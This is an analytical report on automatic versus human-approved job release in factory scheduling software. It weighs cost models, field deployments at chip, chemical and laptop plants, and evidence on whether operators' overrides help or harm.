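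The trade-off is easy to write down for a single type of job. Let s be the saving per job from not waiting for approval, and c the cost per job of extra checks and backup. Let q be the share of jobs that a person would rightly have stopped but the automatic checks let through, and L the average loss from each of those jobs. If a person wouldn't have wrongly stopped any good jobs, automatic release pays when

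s > c + qL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that s is €2, c is €0.50 and q is one in a thousand. Automatic release then pays if the average loss is below €1,500. A steel bracket that needs stripping and repainting would probably fall below that limit, while a spoiled batch of medicine probably would not. If the plant can catch half of the bad releases in time and reverse them at no cost, the limit rises to €3,000, which is why reversibility matters so much in this view.

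The hardest number to find is q. Supporters of automatic release think it is close to zero and add that people also stop good jobs. Supporters of approval think it is higher than the records suggest, because nobody wrote down the checks that operators used to make. A month without errors doesn't prove that q is low, since software errors can arrive in groups. For example, with no rule about printer C, the scheduler might send C no 3-hour jobs for weeks and then ten in a row.

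The executives whom Salgado-Criado interviewed already made similar distinctions. They wanted more human oversight of decisions with serious consequences, and more still where nobody could reverse them. They also considered how many decisions the system made at once. A hotel chain may set a price every day for each room type, rate and future date at each hotel. No one can check them all, so a person looks at a price only if the system flags it as unusual. Small decisions can still add up to a large loss, so managers also monitor the overall results.

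The choice also depended on the system's speed. In slow systems, overseers could watch a dashboard and adjust the settings by hand. Fast systems needed automatic alarms that contained a problem at once and gave people time to find a permanent solution. In a factory, the software could stop sending jobs to a machine as soon as its sensors report a fault, and an engineer could decide when to start again.

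People also need to adjust limits as circumstances change. A data science director at a retail chain told Salgado-Criado that the pricing algorithm maximised margins, but that store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so staff had to change the model directly. Similarly, a production manager at the coating line could give changeovers more weight while the booth cleaner is ill, without needing to approve any individual jobs.

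Salgado-Criado distinguishes control from oversight. He considers a person who approves every decision part of the control system. Someone outside that system still has to check whether the person and the software work well together, and must be able to change the arrangement or withdraw control from it. By this definition, a production manager who reviews the scheduler's results and can switch it off is overseeing it, but a planner who only approves its schedules is not.

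Liu and colleagues propose matching rights to information and accountability. A plant could therefore let the scheduler release a job, because it has the best information about queues across the plant, and let the operator hold the job, because the operator has the best information about the spray gun. Software can't answer for the result as a person can, so a manager would have to be accountable for what the scheduler released. This division would fail if the job started before the operator had time to look.

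Liu and colleagues offer these propositions as relationships for researchers to test. Their field cases show that companies use parts of this approach. Seagate, a leading example of the autonomous fab, ran local trials first and then widened the limits on the scheduler's control in steps.

Under release within limits, the software can hold back an exception only if something in its data marks the job as exceptional, and the wrong powder in the hopper may leave no trace there. Very cautious limits would catch more of these cases but would also send many ordinary jobs to a person. If enough jobs are held back, the arrangement becomes approval by a person again. Salgado-Criado found that companies involved people directly in the decisions where cases needing a person were frequent.

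### Five questions on which the views part

**How large is the gain?** A better schedule and automatic release are separate improvements. Siemens claims savings of up to 20% with planners still involved, so those savings can't be credited to automatic release. The case for automatic release depends on whether removing the approval step adds a substantial further gain, while the case for keeping approval depends on that gain being small. The case for release within limits depends on most of the gain coming from routine jobs, which the software could release while people examined the rest. For learned schedulers, Liu and colleagues add that the return on the investment depends on how many decisions a system makes before changes in the plant force the company to replace it.

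The choice among the three views depends partly on what operators know that the scheduler doesn't. Automatic release is easiest to defend if the scheduling data already contain nearly everything that matters, or if engineers can easily add the missing rules. The case for approval is strongest if operators can learn important facts only at the machine, shortly before the job starts. Setting limits allows for the possibility that operators may know things the scheduler doesn't, but it works only if someone can turn enough of that knowledge into rules about which jobs to hold.

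**What happens to quality?** Automatic release is acceptable only if the software's choices of machine produce no more defects than people's choices did, or if inspection finds the extra defects before they become expensive. Requiring human approval is justified only if there is evidence that people prevent defects which those inspections would miss or find too late. A company that sets limits on automatic release needs a list of risky combinations of product and machine, and must update it as machines wear and products change.

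The argument for automatic release depends on guards and other protective equipment keeping people safe whichever job the software starts. If they do, release is a production decision with little bearing on safety. The argument for approval depends on there being jobs that, when started, create a danger only someone nearby would notice. Release within limits requires identifying those jobs in advance. All three arrangements must meet legal requirements.

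**Does supervision work?** If people approve schedules out of habit, approval adds delay but little protection, which would strengthen the case for automatic release. Supporters of approval need evidence that people refuse bad jobs even when nearly all the jobs they see are good. Under automatic release, someone still has to notice when the scheduler's results get worse, but that person can work from weekly figures. Supervisors would have the hardest task under release within limits, because they would handle few ordinary jobs and still have to make good decisions about the difficult ones.

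## How much throughput and cost automatic allocation saves

Companies that have put scheduling software into their factories report shorter waits, fuller machines and fewer late orders. Six deployments have accounts detailed enough to examine. Four are in plants that make chips, disk-drive parts or displays, one is in a petrochemical plant, and one is in a laptop factory. People who developed the software wrote or helped write every account. None of the six compares a scheduler whose releases people approve with the same scheduler releasing jobs by itself, so they provide more evidence about the value of better allocation than about the value of removing approval.

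### Seagate's wafer plant

Seagate's Springtown plant in Northern Ireland has the longest record of the six, from an offline test in 2020 to results presented in November 2025. Three papers cover the plant, and most of their authors worked for Flexciton.

*Advanced Production Scheduling in a Seagate Technology Wafer Fab* (Kopanos, Xenos and colleagues, 2020) reports an offline test based on nine past snapshots of the machines that measure wafers. The test compared Flexciton's schedules for the next three hours with those from Seagate's own simulator, which followed the plant's dispatching rules. Flexciton's schedules completed 7% more wafers. They also cut the average cycle time, the time a wafer spends waiting and being processed, by about 9%, and by more than 43% for high-priority wafers. The test assumed that every processing time was known exactly, and the schedules were not carried out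 in the plant.

*Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe et al., 2022) describes two schedulers that work together. One plans each group of machines, and the other simulates the whole plant and raises or lowers the priority of individual lots. The field trial ran from March to May 2022, and by June the system was running around the clock. In one example, a lot was due to run at about 8 p.m., but the machine for its next step was down for maintenance until the following day. The plant-wide scheduler delayed the lot by four hours and let others go first. This made no real difference to the lot, which would otherwise have spent those hours in the next queue.

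Managers introduced the system in stages. They could choose which groups of machines it guided and how strongly, so they began with problem areas and small priority changes. Operators helped check its decisions, and managers expanded its control as confidence grew.

Konstantelos and colleagues then calculated the benefit from 12-hour snapshots taken over 14 days, when the system was guiding more than 60% of the plant. Priority-weighted cycle times were 9.79% shorter than if each machine had taken the lot that had waited longest. The improvement over a tuned set of priority rules was only 1.15%, and one class of medium-priority lots did 4.2% worse. The calculation leaves out improvements from the scheduler for each machine group and any benefit that builds up over more than 12 hours, so the full gain could be larger.

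The paper's main field measurement is of specialists' work. Before the trial, specialists set many temporary rules every day, sometimes hundreds, for example to hold lots back from a bottleneck. Once the system was running continuously, the plant averaged fewer than 150 changes to such rules a week. Konstantelos and colleagues call this a decrease of over 300%, but a count can't fall by more than 100%. If they mean that the earlier number was four times the later one, the fall was 75%. That would still save specialists a lot of time, but it doesn't show how many more wafers the plant produced.

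Seagate has since added the planning system that sets production targets for the whole plant. In 2024, Steele and colleagues reported better throughput and a steadier flow of work but gave no figures. Robert Wallace of Seagate and Jamie Potter, Flexciton's chief executive, gave figures a year later in a slide presentation, *Autonomous production planning with Flex Planner & Spotlight*. The planner went live in October 2024 and has made all the plant's planning decisions since the end of November 2024. It plans the next two to four weeks, so it works at a higher level than a system that releases jobs at individual machines.

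Wallace and Potter report that cycle time improved by at least 8% over five months, while the amount of work in the plant rose by about 16%. Since a fuller plant normally has longer queues, this is a better result than the 8% alone suggests. But the comparison is with the plant's own past, so other changes during those months may have contributed. Their figures for lateness are inconsistent. One slide gives a 10% fall in the number of lots more than seven days behind plan, and the summary slide gives 70%. The reduction in the spread of early and late lots is 30% on one slide and 57% on the other. The slides may cover different periods, but without an explanation neither pair of figures is strong evidence.

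### Plants where people still release the work

At its chip plant in Palm Bay, Florida, Renesas used Flexciton's scheduler in the diffusion area, where furnaces process many wafers at once. Fuller batches save money because the furnaces are expensive to run, but the first wafers to arrive have to wait for the rest. Every five minutes, the scheduler sent a new plan to the dispatch list, the screen where operators choose their next batch. Operators could deviate from the plan, so the results depend partly on how often they followed it.

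*Deploying an Advanced A.I. Diffusion Scheduler at a Renesas Fab* (Adamson, Maguire and colleagues, 2023) compares September 2022, before the scheduler was in use, with June 2023, when it was, because the plant had similar amounts of work in both months. The average batch grew by 36% at the cleaning machines and by 13% at the furnaces, while cycle time got slightly worse at both. Renesas had asked for better batching, so the authors count this as a success, and it probably was one. But the change trades time for lower running costs, and the paper doesn't give a monetary value for either. Three of the five authors worked for Flexciton and one for Renesas.

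At LG Chem's plant in Daesan, South Korea, the scheduler plans the processing of naphtha, a petroleum liquid that the plant breaks down into raw materials for other chemicals. *Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling Optimization using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Hong, Yoon and colleagues from LG's AI research arm and LG Chem, describes three stages: unloading the naphtha, blending it and feeding it to the furnaces. Liu and colleagues report that staff upload the current data, inspect several candidate schedules and choose the one the plant will follow. The reported profit gains come from a simulator, so they don't measure what the plant has gained from using the system.

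A year later, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Enhancing Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling via Population-Based Multi-Scenario Planning* that the system was still in use, but that a single poor action can invalidate a plan covering several weeks. They proposed a planning method to work alongside the learned policy. When one step can ruin a plan, a good average score is weak evidence that the next plan is safe to use, and the staff who choose among the candidates may be preventing losses that the simulator's average doesn't show.

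The biggest claimed gains come from Lenovo's laptop factory in Hefei, China. According to *Reinforcement Learning Greatly Improves Production Efficiency in Large Manufacturing Plants*, a page by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, each scheduling run must assign more than 6,000 orders to 43 assembly lines in four plants. The orders cover over 200,000 laptops, and each model can be built on only some of the lines. The planning team used to do this twice a day through long hours of discussion.

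Lenovo replaced this process with a learned scheduler. *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that scheduling time fell from six hours to 30 minutes, the order backlog fell by 20% and the order fulfilment rate improved by 23%. It also credits the project with extra revenue of $1.91 billion in 2019 and $2.69 billion in 2020.

Revenue is a poor measure of savings, because Lenovo still had to pay for the parts and labour in any extra laptops. Demand for laptops was also unusually strong in 2020, when offices and schools closed. Liu and colleagues point out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the scheduler's effect from other changes. Lenovo achieved the gain, whatever its size, with planners still reviewing and approving the schedules. The software reschedules the remaining work around any changes they lock in.

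### Plants where software releases the work

The learned photolithography scheduler comes closer to automatic release. Photolithography uses light to print circuit patterns, here for phone displays, and is often a bottleneck. *Practical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Photolithography Scheduler in Mass Production* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the learned scheduler with the existing rule-based one over a year of actual production. The plant probably belongs to Samsung Display, since the paper's first author worked there at the time of an earlier study, *On Scheduling a Photolithograhy Toolset Based on a Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Morrison, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

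Both schedulers propose an allocation, and a program picks the one that scores better on fixed performance measures. Filters remove unavailable actions. Liu and colleagues report that the published comparison covers four consecutive months, with about 480 decisions a day. Kim and colleagues found that the learned scheduler was better at meeting the targets for each step, spent less time on setups and assigned lots better. In their summary, they call the improvement in meeting targets "remarkable" but give no figure.

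This is good evidence that a learned scheduler can work in a real plant for a long time. However, the rule-based scheduler was always available, so the plant never had to rely on the learned one alone. The published record also does not report how often people intervened or how often something failed, so nobody can say what the plant would have lost if the program had picked the wrong proposal.

*Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chipmaker Micron has gone further. Seven of the paper's nine authors worked for minds.ai, the supplier. When a machine at Micron is idle, every waiting job gets a score based on several weighted factors, and the machine takes the job with the highest score. Engineers used to set these weights by hand. A learned policy now adjusts them to suit the work waiting at each machine.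 At first, nobody acted on its suggestions. Engineers then decided at each shift whether to follow them, and eventually the policy ran by itself.

This study compares the policy with weights that engineers chose, which is closer to human judgement than most studies get. But those weights were preset, and an engineer who responds to events during a shift might do better. A chart shows the percentage increase in wafers processed by bottleneck machines in each shift. Where the policy brought no improvement or made things worse, the chart shows zero, because the system went back to the engineers' settings. That's a sensible safeguard, but a chart that can't go below zero will look favourable even if some of the policy's decisions were bad.

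### What the software has to beat

The measured gain from automatic allocation depends heavily on what it is compared with. Over the same two weeks at one Seagate plant, the scheduler was almost 10% better than a simple rule and about 1% better than a good set of rules, so better rules alone would have achieved most of the larger gain. The simulated printer fleet's gain of nearly 40% was measured against uncoordinated printers, so it also doesn't show how much automatic allocation improves on good rules.

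A fair test would also include the people who correct the rules, such as the specialists at Springtown with their temporary rules, as Kröger and colleagues accept. These corrections may help or harm, so unless the comparison includes them, nobody knows whether they would make the software's advantage smaller or larger.

In their August 2026 study, Kröger and colleagues simulated a coating line. Parts came in four colours, with random arrival times and due dates, and most stations broke down at random. The load varied from about 75% to 140% of the line's capacity. Whenever a powder booth needed a part to coat, the learned scheduler could either wait or choose a colour. If it chose a colour, the booth took the part of that colour with the earliest due date.

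They trained two versions with standard reinforcement learning methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Deep Q-Networks (DQN), and compared them with two kinds of dispatching rule. One takes the part with the earliest due date. The other takes the part that needs the least setup, and some versions of it wait until a minimum number of parts has built up, so that more colours are available. The table gives averages over all the loads, with 100 simulated runs at each. Deviation is the distance from the planned finishing time, with earliness counted at half.

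| Method | Setup time per part | Deviation from plan | Unfinished parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7 | 1,144 | 54 |
| DQN | 43.0 | 940 | 145 |
| Least setup, no minimum | 67.1 | 1,210 | 57 |
| Least setup, at least 5 waiting | 50.2 | 1,112 | 61 |
| Least setup, at least 30 waiting | 40.2 | 6,283 | 180 |
| Earliest due date | 83.2 | 1,489 | 73 |

PPO is the best all-round method here. It needed 62% less setup time than the earliest-due-date rule, kept closer to the plan and left fewer parts unfinished. Compared with the least-setup rule with five parts waiting, it needed 37% less setup time and left 12% fewer parts unfinished, but deviated about 3% more from the plan. That gain is still useful but much smaller, so the estimated saving depends on which rule PPO is compared with. Judging a method on a single measure can mislead, since DQN kept closest to the planned times but left more than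 twice as many parts unfinished as PPO.

The learned schedulers also had more information than the rules, which used only the due dates or colours of the waiting parts. They received data on which stations before and after the booths were working, which colours were on their way and how long the later queues were. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from this extra information, part of which is also available to an operator who can see the blue station standing idle. Kröger and colleagues left out transport times and worker availability. They plan to compare their scheduler with people in real production, which would be a much better test than comparing it with another dispatching rule.

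### Why a faster calculation can save so little

The delay that matters to a factory is the time from an event on the shop floor to the start of the right job. Papers on scheduling often report how quickly the software produces a schedule, which may be a small part of that delay. At Springtown, the schedulers received new data every five minutes, and a schedule for a group of machines took up to five minutes to compute. A breakdown just after an update could take almost ten minutes to affect the schedule. If a faster solver cut the calculation to five seconds, the longest wait would still be just over five minutes.

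Learned schedulers have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues note that the complete system can take longer to respond than the model takes to produce its output, because other software may have to turn that output into a full schedule, repair it and check it. The outputs of two equally fast models can need very different amounts of this further work.

Waiting for a planner's approval delays production only if a machine is standing idle. Konstantelos and colleagues write that the busiest machines in a chip plant can have several days of work queued in front of them. If a planner takes ten minutes to approve a lot that has four hours left to wait, the lot is not delayed. The delay matters when a machine has just become free or broken down and nobody has approved the next job. A plant could therefore get much of the benefit of automatic release by using it only in those cases.

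Approval also takes people's time, even when it delays nothing. If each check took one minute, the photolithography plant's 480 decisions a day would require eight hours of checking, roughly one person's working day, while a factory with 20 decisions a day would need 20 minutes. Removing the checks would save that time, and a plant can estimate the saving without assuming that its schedules will improve.

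A company has to weigh these savings against costs that the published accounts rarely include. Somebody has to build and maintain the simulator or the data feed, test the system, monitor it, update it and keep another way of producing schedules for when it fails. Liu and colleagues found no common basis for comparing these costs over a system's life. Sood and colleagues say that updating Micron's policies creates no extra work for the engineers, because an automated process retrains them and releases new versions. This moves the work to whoever runs that process, and the supplier presumably charges for it.

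Suppose, for illustration, that a scheduler costs €200,000 to install and saves €1 per job after its running costs. At 480 jobs a day, it takes nearly 14 months to pay for itself. If a new product line forces the company to rebuild the scheduler after a year, the company has lost about €25,000, even though every monthly report showed a saving.

### How many errors cancel the gain

The condition for automatic release to pay, s > c + qL, can be rewritten as a net gain that allows for people's own errors:

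net gain per job = saving − (added error probability × loss per error) − cost of checking.

The added error probability is the chance of a costly error under automatic release minus the chance when a person approves the job, so it can be negative.

Suppose automatic release saves €2 per job, each error costs €5,000 and checking is free. These figures are invented for illustration. The gain disappears when automatic release adds one error per 2,500 jobs (2 ÷ 5,000), which at 480 jobs a day is about one every five days. If the company wrongly credited automatic release with the whole benefit of a better schedule, say €10 per job, it would think it broke even at one extra error per 500 jobs, when it would actually be losing €8 per job.

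Checks can be worth paying for. Suppose the extra errors occur once in 2,500 jobs, costing €2 per job on average, and an automatic check costs €0.50 per job. The check pays for itself if it catches more than a quarter of those errors. If it catches half, the expected loss falls to €1 and the company gains €0.50 per job instead of nothing. The same check would waste money on cheap brackets with a loss of €50 per error, because the errors would cost only €0.02 per job.

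Finding out whether a plant is on the right side of the limit is much harder. If approval had prevented every costly error, the plant could simply check whether any occurred under automatic release. About 7,500 consecutive jobs without one would then give 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 2,500, provided that errors occur independently and are discovered quickly. At 480 jobs a day, that takes about 16 days.

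Suppose one job in 500 already goes wrong when people approve the work. One extra error in every 2,500 jobs would raise the error rate from 0.20% to 0.24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a conventional statistical test, a plant would need about 215,000 jobs with human approval and another 215,000 without it. At 480 jobs a day, each set would take about 15 months. The photolithography scheduler's four months of published comparison cover about 58,000 decisions, enough to show an improvement in setup times but far too few to detect such a small change in the error rate.

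Few factories will run such a test, and many would change their products or machines before it finished. In practice, a company will have to estimate the added errors from what it knows about their causes, starting with why operators have refused or moved jobs.

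## What operators know that the scheduling data do not contain

Records seldom show why an operator refused or moved a job, as when the yellow part ran before the blue one. One way to recover the reasons is to list the functions that the operator's choice served and ask whether a sensor, a rule or a separate check could take over each one.

### Inside the choice of a job

Suppose the pump on one booth has sounded rough since yesterday's repair. The operator runs plain brackets there and sends a job with a demanding finish to the other booth. A vibration sensor might detect the same problem, and a rule could keep demanding jobs away from any machine for a day after a repair. But sensors mostly detect the faults that engineers anticipated when fitting them. An operator is still needed to notice an odd noise that has no alarm threshold and to judge which jobs the problem would affect.

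Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, found that craft workers overruled an AI system's forecasts partly because they had sensory and local information that the system did not use. They also did so for reasons that made no economic sense but mattered to their craft.

A schedule also assumes that materials and tools are in their recorded locations. *Human factors and emerging needs in aerospace manufacturing planning and scheduling* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2024) includes an account from an aircraft maker's employee of a case where they were not. A machine had to be moved by crane, but overnight someone had failed to clear away some brackets, and the crane was in the wrong place.

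Scanning tools whenever they move would prevent many of these surprises. *AI-Assisted Integrative Workforce and Capacity Management* (Perevalova, Oette and Findeisen, 2025) proposes a system for an assembly plant that shows workers only the jobs for which the material, the machine and their own qualifications are ready. It also takes account of a worker's intolerance to an adhesive. But the material and machine data refresh only once an hour. If someone borrows a fixture at 10:05, the system may keep offering the job until 11:00, so someone still has to check that the fixture is there before starting.

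Software can do most of the work of foreseeing a stoppage further down the line. The plant already has a signal showing whether the blue station is running, and the learned scheduler in the coating-line study received it. How long the stoppage will last is harder to encode, but the operator may know because the mechanic mentioned that the spare part was coming on Thursday. At the aircraft maker, the obstacle can be the weather, because strong wind can make it impossible to move tall parts such as the tail fin between buildings. A weather feed would cover this, but someone would first have to recognise the need for one.

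A job can also be pointless because it is too early. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), the scheduler could have delayed one product by a day without changing its score, because the score penalised lateness but not the cost of storing goods finished early. A planner who knew the warehouse was full would wait. The paper suggests penalising early completion as well, which would account for the storage cost but not for other reasons to wait.

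An operator can hold a job without knowing what is wrong with it. If an order for 300 brackets arrives as 3,000, the operator can find that odd and phone someone. To stop the same order, software needs a limit that somebody set in advance. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca give two examples from online pricing in *Believing in Analytics*, where algorithms offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny. The penny prices cost small sellers up to £100,000. A shopkeeper would have stopped both, and so would simple upper and lower price limits. Limits help much less when each entry on the ticket is normal but the combination is wrong, such as an indoor coating on a bracket for an outdoor sign.

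Negotiating priorities is the hardest function to replace. At the aircraft maker, the final assembly line and the test-flight crews compete for the same towing teams. Scheduling software can divide the teams according to weights, but it can't ask a customer whether the whole order is really needed tomorrow. *Production Scheduling Theory*, which draws on consulting work in Australasia, reports that managers often negotiate for enough capacity to make scheduling fairly easy. A solver normally takes capacity as given, so this bargaining is outside the problem it solves. But a planner or production manager can do it away from the machine while the software releases the jobs.

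Operators can also help explain what went wrong. If an engineer finds bad parts, the person who ran them may remember that the powder looked damp. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* proposes its decision log partly because automated rescheduling may shift responsibility for missed deadlines from people to the algorithm. The log can show how the algorithm calculated a schedule, often more accurately than a person could from memory, but it will not include observations such as the damp powder.

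### What planners do all day

Researchers have studied planners in factories since the early 1960s. Most of the people they observed drew up or managed the day's list of jobs, so the evidence about planners is better than the evidence about operators at the machine.

MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, reviews the main studies. Some early researchers tried to express a planner's decisions as a formula. In 1967, Hurst and McNamara described how a planner in a textile mill assigned orders to combinations of machines, and they expressed the decision rules as one equation. They left out whatever they considered subjective, which may have included much of the knowledge that is missing from scheduling data.

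Later researchers paid more attention to what the formulas missed. *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988), by McKay and colleagues, used a preliminary field study to argue that the theory applied only to shops that were "fundamentally static". McKay's group then published a field study of a circuit-board plant in 1995. The plant's official scheduling procedure differed from the one people followed. The scheduler depended on a network of informants, and internal politics required more than one version of the schedule. Unstable conditions made the decisions hard to automate.

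Van der Krogt notes that researchers use "scheduling problem" to mean putting jobs in order, while schedulers use it to mean the difficulties of the day. In the field studies by McKay and by Wiers, schedulers did not treat the current situation as fixed, whereas a solver can change only what someone has defined as a variable.

Jackson and colleagues (2004) observed and interviewed schedulers in several industries and found that they spent little time producing schedules, because in most cases an information system had already done it. Their work was to get the schedule carried out, for example by checking data, chasing materials and dealing with problems before they stopped production. This finding bears most directly on automatic release.

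Jackson and colleagues divide this work into three kinds of task. Formal tasks are those the company sets, such as keeping the plant loaded. Maintenance tasks, such as validating data from different sources, make the formal tasks possible. Compensation tasks make up for failures elsewhere, such as someone not ordering material on time.

If making the schedule is a small part of the job, software that makes schedules replaces only that part. But a company can also remove some compensation tasks by fixing the failures behind them, as MacCarthy suggests. He cites a study of a lingerie factory that questioned whether all of the production manager's scheduling activities added value. So a plant that lists everything its planners do will overestimate what it needs to replace.

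Planners do not all know or do the same things. Wiers studied four schedulers at a truck manufacturer in 1996 and found that they behaved differently, with some making what he called "nervous" decisions. Software modeled on one planner may therefore schedule jobs differently from software modeled on another planner at the same company.

Morandini and colleagues heard about similar problems between October 2023 and January 2024, even though factories now have far more data than when most of these studies took place. They interviewed 15 people at one large European aircraft maker, all with at least four years' experience of planning and scheduling. Three researchers analysed the transcripts separately and resolved disagreements by discussion.

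The problems fell into three groups: managing workers and customers, setting priorities, and dealing with the unexpected. Finding the right people for the work was the most common problem, with a count of nine, compared with six for machine availability, four for quality problems and three for the weather. Interviewees also described rules that planners had worked out for themselves. One said that if two tasks were otherwise equal, the one more prone to errors should go first. Another described an assembly line where ten stations move forward together every three days. If a station is behind on the second day, its work takes priority because it would otherwise hold up the other nine.

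The study has clear limits. Company experts guided the choice of participants, and two of the five authors worked for Airbus. Participants described their difficulties in interviews, but nobody measured how well they handled them. Most of these difficulties could be recorded as data. A computer can store wind limits, crane positions and late deliveries, and the rule about the ten stations would be easy to program. The interviews are better evidence that there is a lot to encode, and that people often discover a new item only when it stops a job.

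### Whether people's changes help

Operators can have information the software lacks and still make bad changes to its schedule. The best tests of this come from warehouses, shops and pricing, where companies have recorded large numbers of decisions. None of the workers in these tests assigned production jobs to machines.

Perhaps the closest case is packing at Alibaba Group's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use, which items to put in it and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. According to slides by Imdahl summarising the study, packing took about 50% longer, and about three-quarters of the changes of box were to a larger one.

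Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from an algorithm's instructions. In "information deviations", workers know something the algorithm doesn't and find a better solution. "Complexity deviations" happen partly because workers dislike carrying out complicated instructions.

Sun and colleagues then designed an algorithm that anticipates workers' changes, and randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. They report that, among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because the orders were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the new instructions were better, but it doesn't show that workers should have followed the old ones. If the items didn't fit in the box, banning larger boxes would have left the order unpacked.

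Retail experiments give more evidence of harmful changes. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers repeatedly delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. The paper suggests behavioural bias as a possible cause, although a manager with good local information might also do both at times. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that managers' overrides at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced profitability overall, but that their effect varied over a product's life cycle.

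*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on field data from a large retailer, offers a likely explanation for such differences. Managers could improve on the model when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but they could make results worse when they responded to pressure from other people or had the wrong incentives. In a factory, discretion might help with a new product or a machine that has just been overhauled, and might do harm when a sales manager keeps calling the shop floor about one order.

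Retail managers may be a poor guide to what operators can contribute, however. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a handful of managers who can override decisions about which car parts to stock in thousands of stores. They can't inspect every shelf, whereas an operator stands next to the machine. The retail results may therefore understate the value of local knowledge, especially when an operator's reason for overriding the schedule is physical.

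Companies can accept some overrides and reject others. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied pricing at a large European online retailer in two field experiments covering around 700,000 products. Some of the staff's price changes improved results and others harmed them, but software could predict how good a change would be, which makes it possible to block the harmful ones. This would be harder in a factory, because staff there make fewer overrides and seldom learn what would have happened without them.

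Operators sometimes override the scheduler more because of its past mistakes than because of anything they know about the job. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to errors by AI systems than to those by traditional models, making larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly. Some caution after an error is sensible, but an operator who rejects the scheduler's next ten allocations because the last one was wrong is not acting on new information about those jobs.

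To separate private information from habit or distrust, an analyst can ask whether the operator would still want the change if the scheduler had the same facts. If the blue station has failed and the scheduler hasn't received the signal, supplying the signal removes the reason for the override. If the operator would run yellow anyway, the cause is habit, distrust or a disagreement about goals. The pattern of changes can also help identify the cause. Habit tends to produce the same change in different circumstances, and distrust produces a burst of changes after an obvious error. Changes based on private information are more likely to concern one machine or material, and a later inspection can often confirm the reason.

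### The evidence from factories

*Case study on scheduling cyclic conveyor belts* (2019) has one of the few direct comparisons between people and algorithms on real factory jobs. It compares workers' schedules for moulds on a conveyor belt with schedules from several algorithms. In many jobs, none of the algorithms beat the workers. In many others, the algorithms saved some steps, and in a few they saved many.

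According to the paper, the largest savings probably came from jobs that something outside the model had delayed, rather than from jobs that workers had planned badly. If a breakdown held up the real belt, the delay would lengthen the workers' schedule but not the algorithm's, which assumes that nothing breaks. Any comparison with past production has this problem, and it can make a person who handled a disruption well look like a poor scheduler.

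The newer factory studies do not settle the question. Perevalova and colleagues describe a design but give no measured results. For *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, ten experts rated a scheduler's allocations in 16 sessions. Their ratings record their opinions of the system and do not measure what a factory would gain from their changes. A wider review, *Marrying math and mind* (2025), found that research on production planning mainly concerns algorithms, and drew on forecasting research for evidence about people's biases. In *Artificial Intelligence and Operations*, Dai and Swaminathan (2026) treat the value of combining people and AI as dependent on the setting, without assuming a benefit.

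A factory that measures its overrides should add up what they save and cost, because counting the good and bad ones can mislead. In an invented example, an operator makes 100 changes in a month. Ninety-eight are habit, and each wastes €20 of cleaning time. The other two prevent errors that would have cost €5,000 each. A report on setup times would show that 98% of the changes were wasteful, but together the 100 changes saved €8,040. If the operator prevented only one such error every six months, the changes would cost more than they saved.

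When an operator prevents an error, there is no bad part to count. A plant could get some of the missing evidence by having a second person inspect the machine and material whenever an operator holds a job. If the powder is the wrong blue, the hold was justified. If nobody can find a problem, the hold may still have been justified, but a long run of such cases would suggest that the operator was holding jobs out of habit.

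### Turning knowledge into rules

The simplest way to capture operators' knowledge is to ask for a reason whenever they change or hold a job. The comment field that accompanies a start command could serve as a model, provided that people fill it in. A short list of reasons, such as a strange noise, missing material or a stopped station downstream, would make the answers easy to count, and a blank field would allow for other reasons. The list should also include pressure from the sales manager, though operators may need reassurance before they choose it.

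Perevalova and colleagues would log the jobs that workers choose and any changes to the system's settings. Planners would then spend less time on individual jobs and more on adjusting priorities and limits. But workers would choose from a list the software had already filtered. To learn from them, the system would also need to record when they thought a job was missing from the list or should not have been on it.

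If several operators report that printer C leaves ridges on 3-hour jobs, an engineer can test the printer and, if they are right, add a constraint that bars it from those jobs. The test is worthwhile because a wrong constraint also costs money. It keeps a good machine off jobs it could do, and the scheduler will apply it without flagging the error.

Planners also keep some constraints after the reasons for them have gone. INFORMS's *Getting to the Obvious Answer the Hard Way* describes planners who would accept an optimiser only if it followed all their existing rules. Some rules reflected real limits, such as the speed of a line or the number of workers. Others were old political compromises, or "ghost constraints" left over from conditions that no longer existed. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they left the optimiser very few options. This is a single account from practice,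 with no comparison, but most planners could probably name a rule whose reason nobody remembers.

It is sensible to record who asked for each constraint and why, and to set a date for reviewing it. The ban on printer C could then end when someone repairs the printer. Safety rules should stay in force until a responsible person removes them. Using production scheduling as the example, Denno (2024), in *Cognitive Work in Future Manufacturing Systems*, treats this sort of revision as a continuing part of an engineer's work, which AI might support.

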